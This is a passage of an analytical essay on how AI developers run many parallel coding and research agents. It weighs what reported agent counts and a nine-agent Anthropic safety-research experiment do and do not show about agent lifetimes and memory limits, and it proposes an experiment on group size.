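In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents run at the same time on one of its internal platforms. This shows that a leading developer uses parallel instances on a large scale, but not that it prefers short-lived ones. To keep 30,000 agents running, Anthropic would have to start 30,000 a day if each ran for a day, or about 4.3 million a day if each ran for ten minutes.

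The count also doesn't show how many agents share a project. Thirty thousand agents could be working on 30,000 separate projects, each continuing the work of many earlier agents, or on 300 projects with 100 agents each. Some may be reviewing a few lines of code, and others may be waiting for a test to finish. Even a complete list of running times wouldn't show whether an agent was continuing earlier work from notes. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but they found no data on any developer's total spending on running models for research.

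In a smaller experiment at Anthropic, nine parallel agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem and shared their findings in a common forum, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Over 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, they closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week.

The nine agents' 800 hours average 89 hours each, enough time to write about 32 million tokens at full speed. Even if the agents spent nine tenths of their time waiting for experiments, each would have filled a million-token window about three times. The project therefore probably ran instances in parallel and used several successive contexts for each line of work. A single agent would have needed 33 days for the same 800 hours, which is a good reason to use nine regardless of memory limits.

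The experiment did not compare its setup with one agent working for 800 hours, or with 90 agents working for about nine hours each. Trammell proposes a similar test, in which increasingly large groups of agents work for a fixed time on a well-defined problem, such as NanoGPT training. Researchers could see the group size at which extra agents begin to duplicate work, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools. If they also varied how long each agent keeps its context and whether it inherits notes, they could measure how much the best number of agents depends on memory limits.
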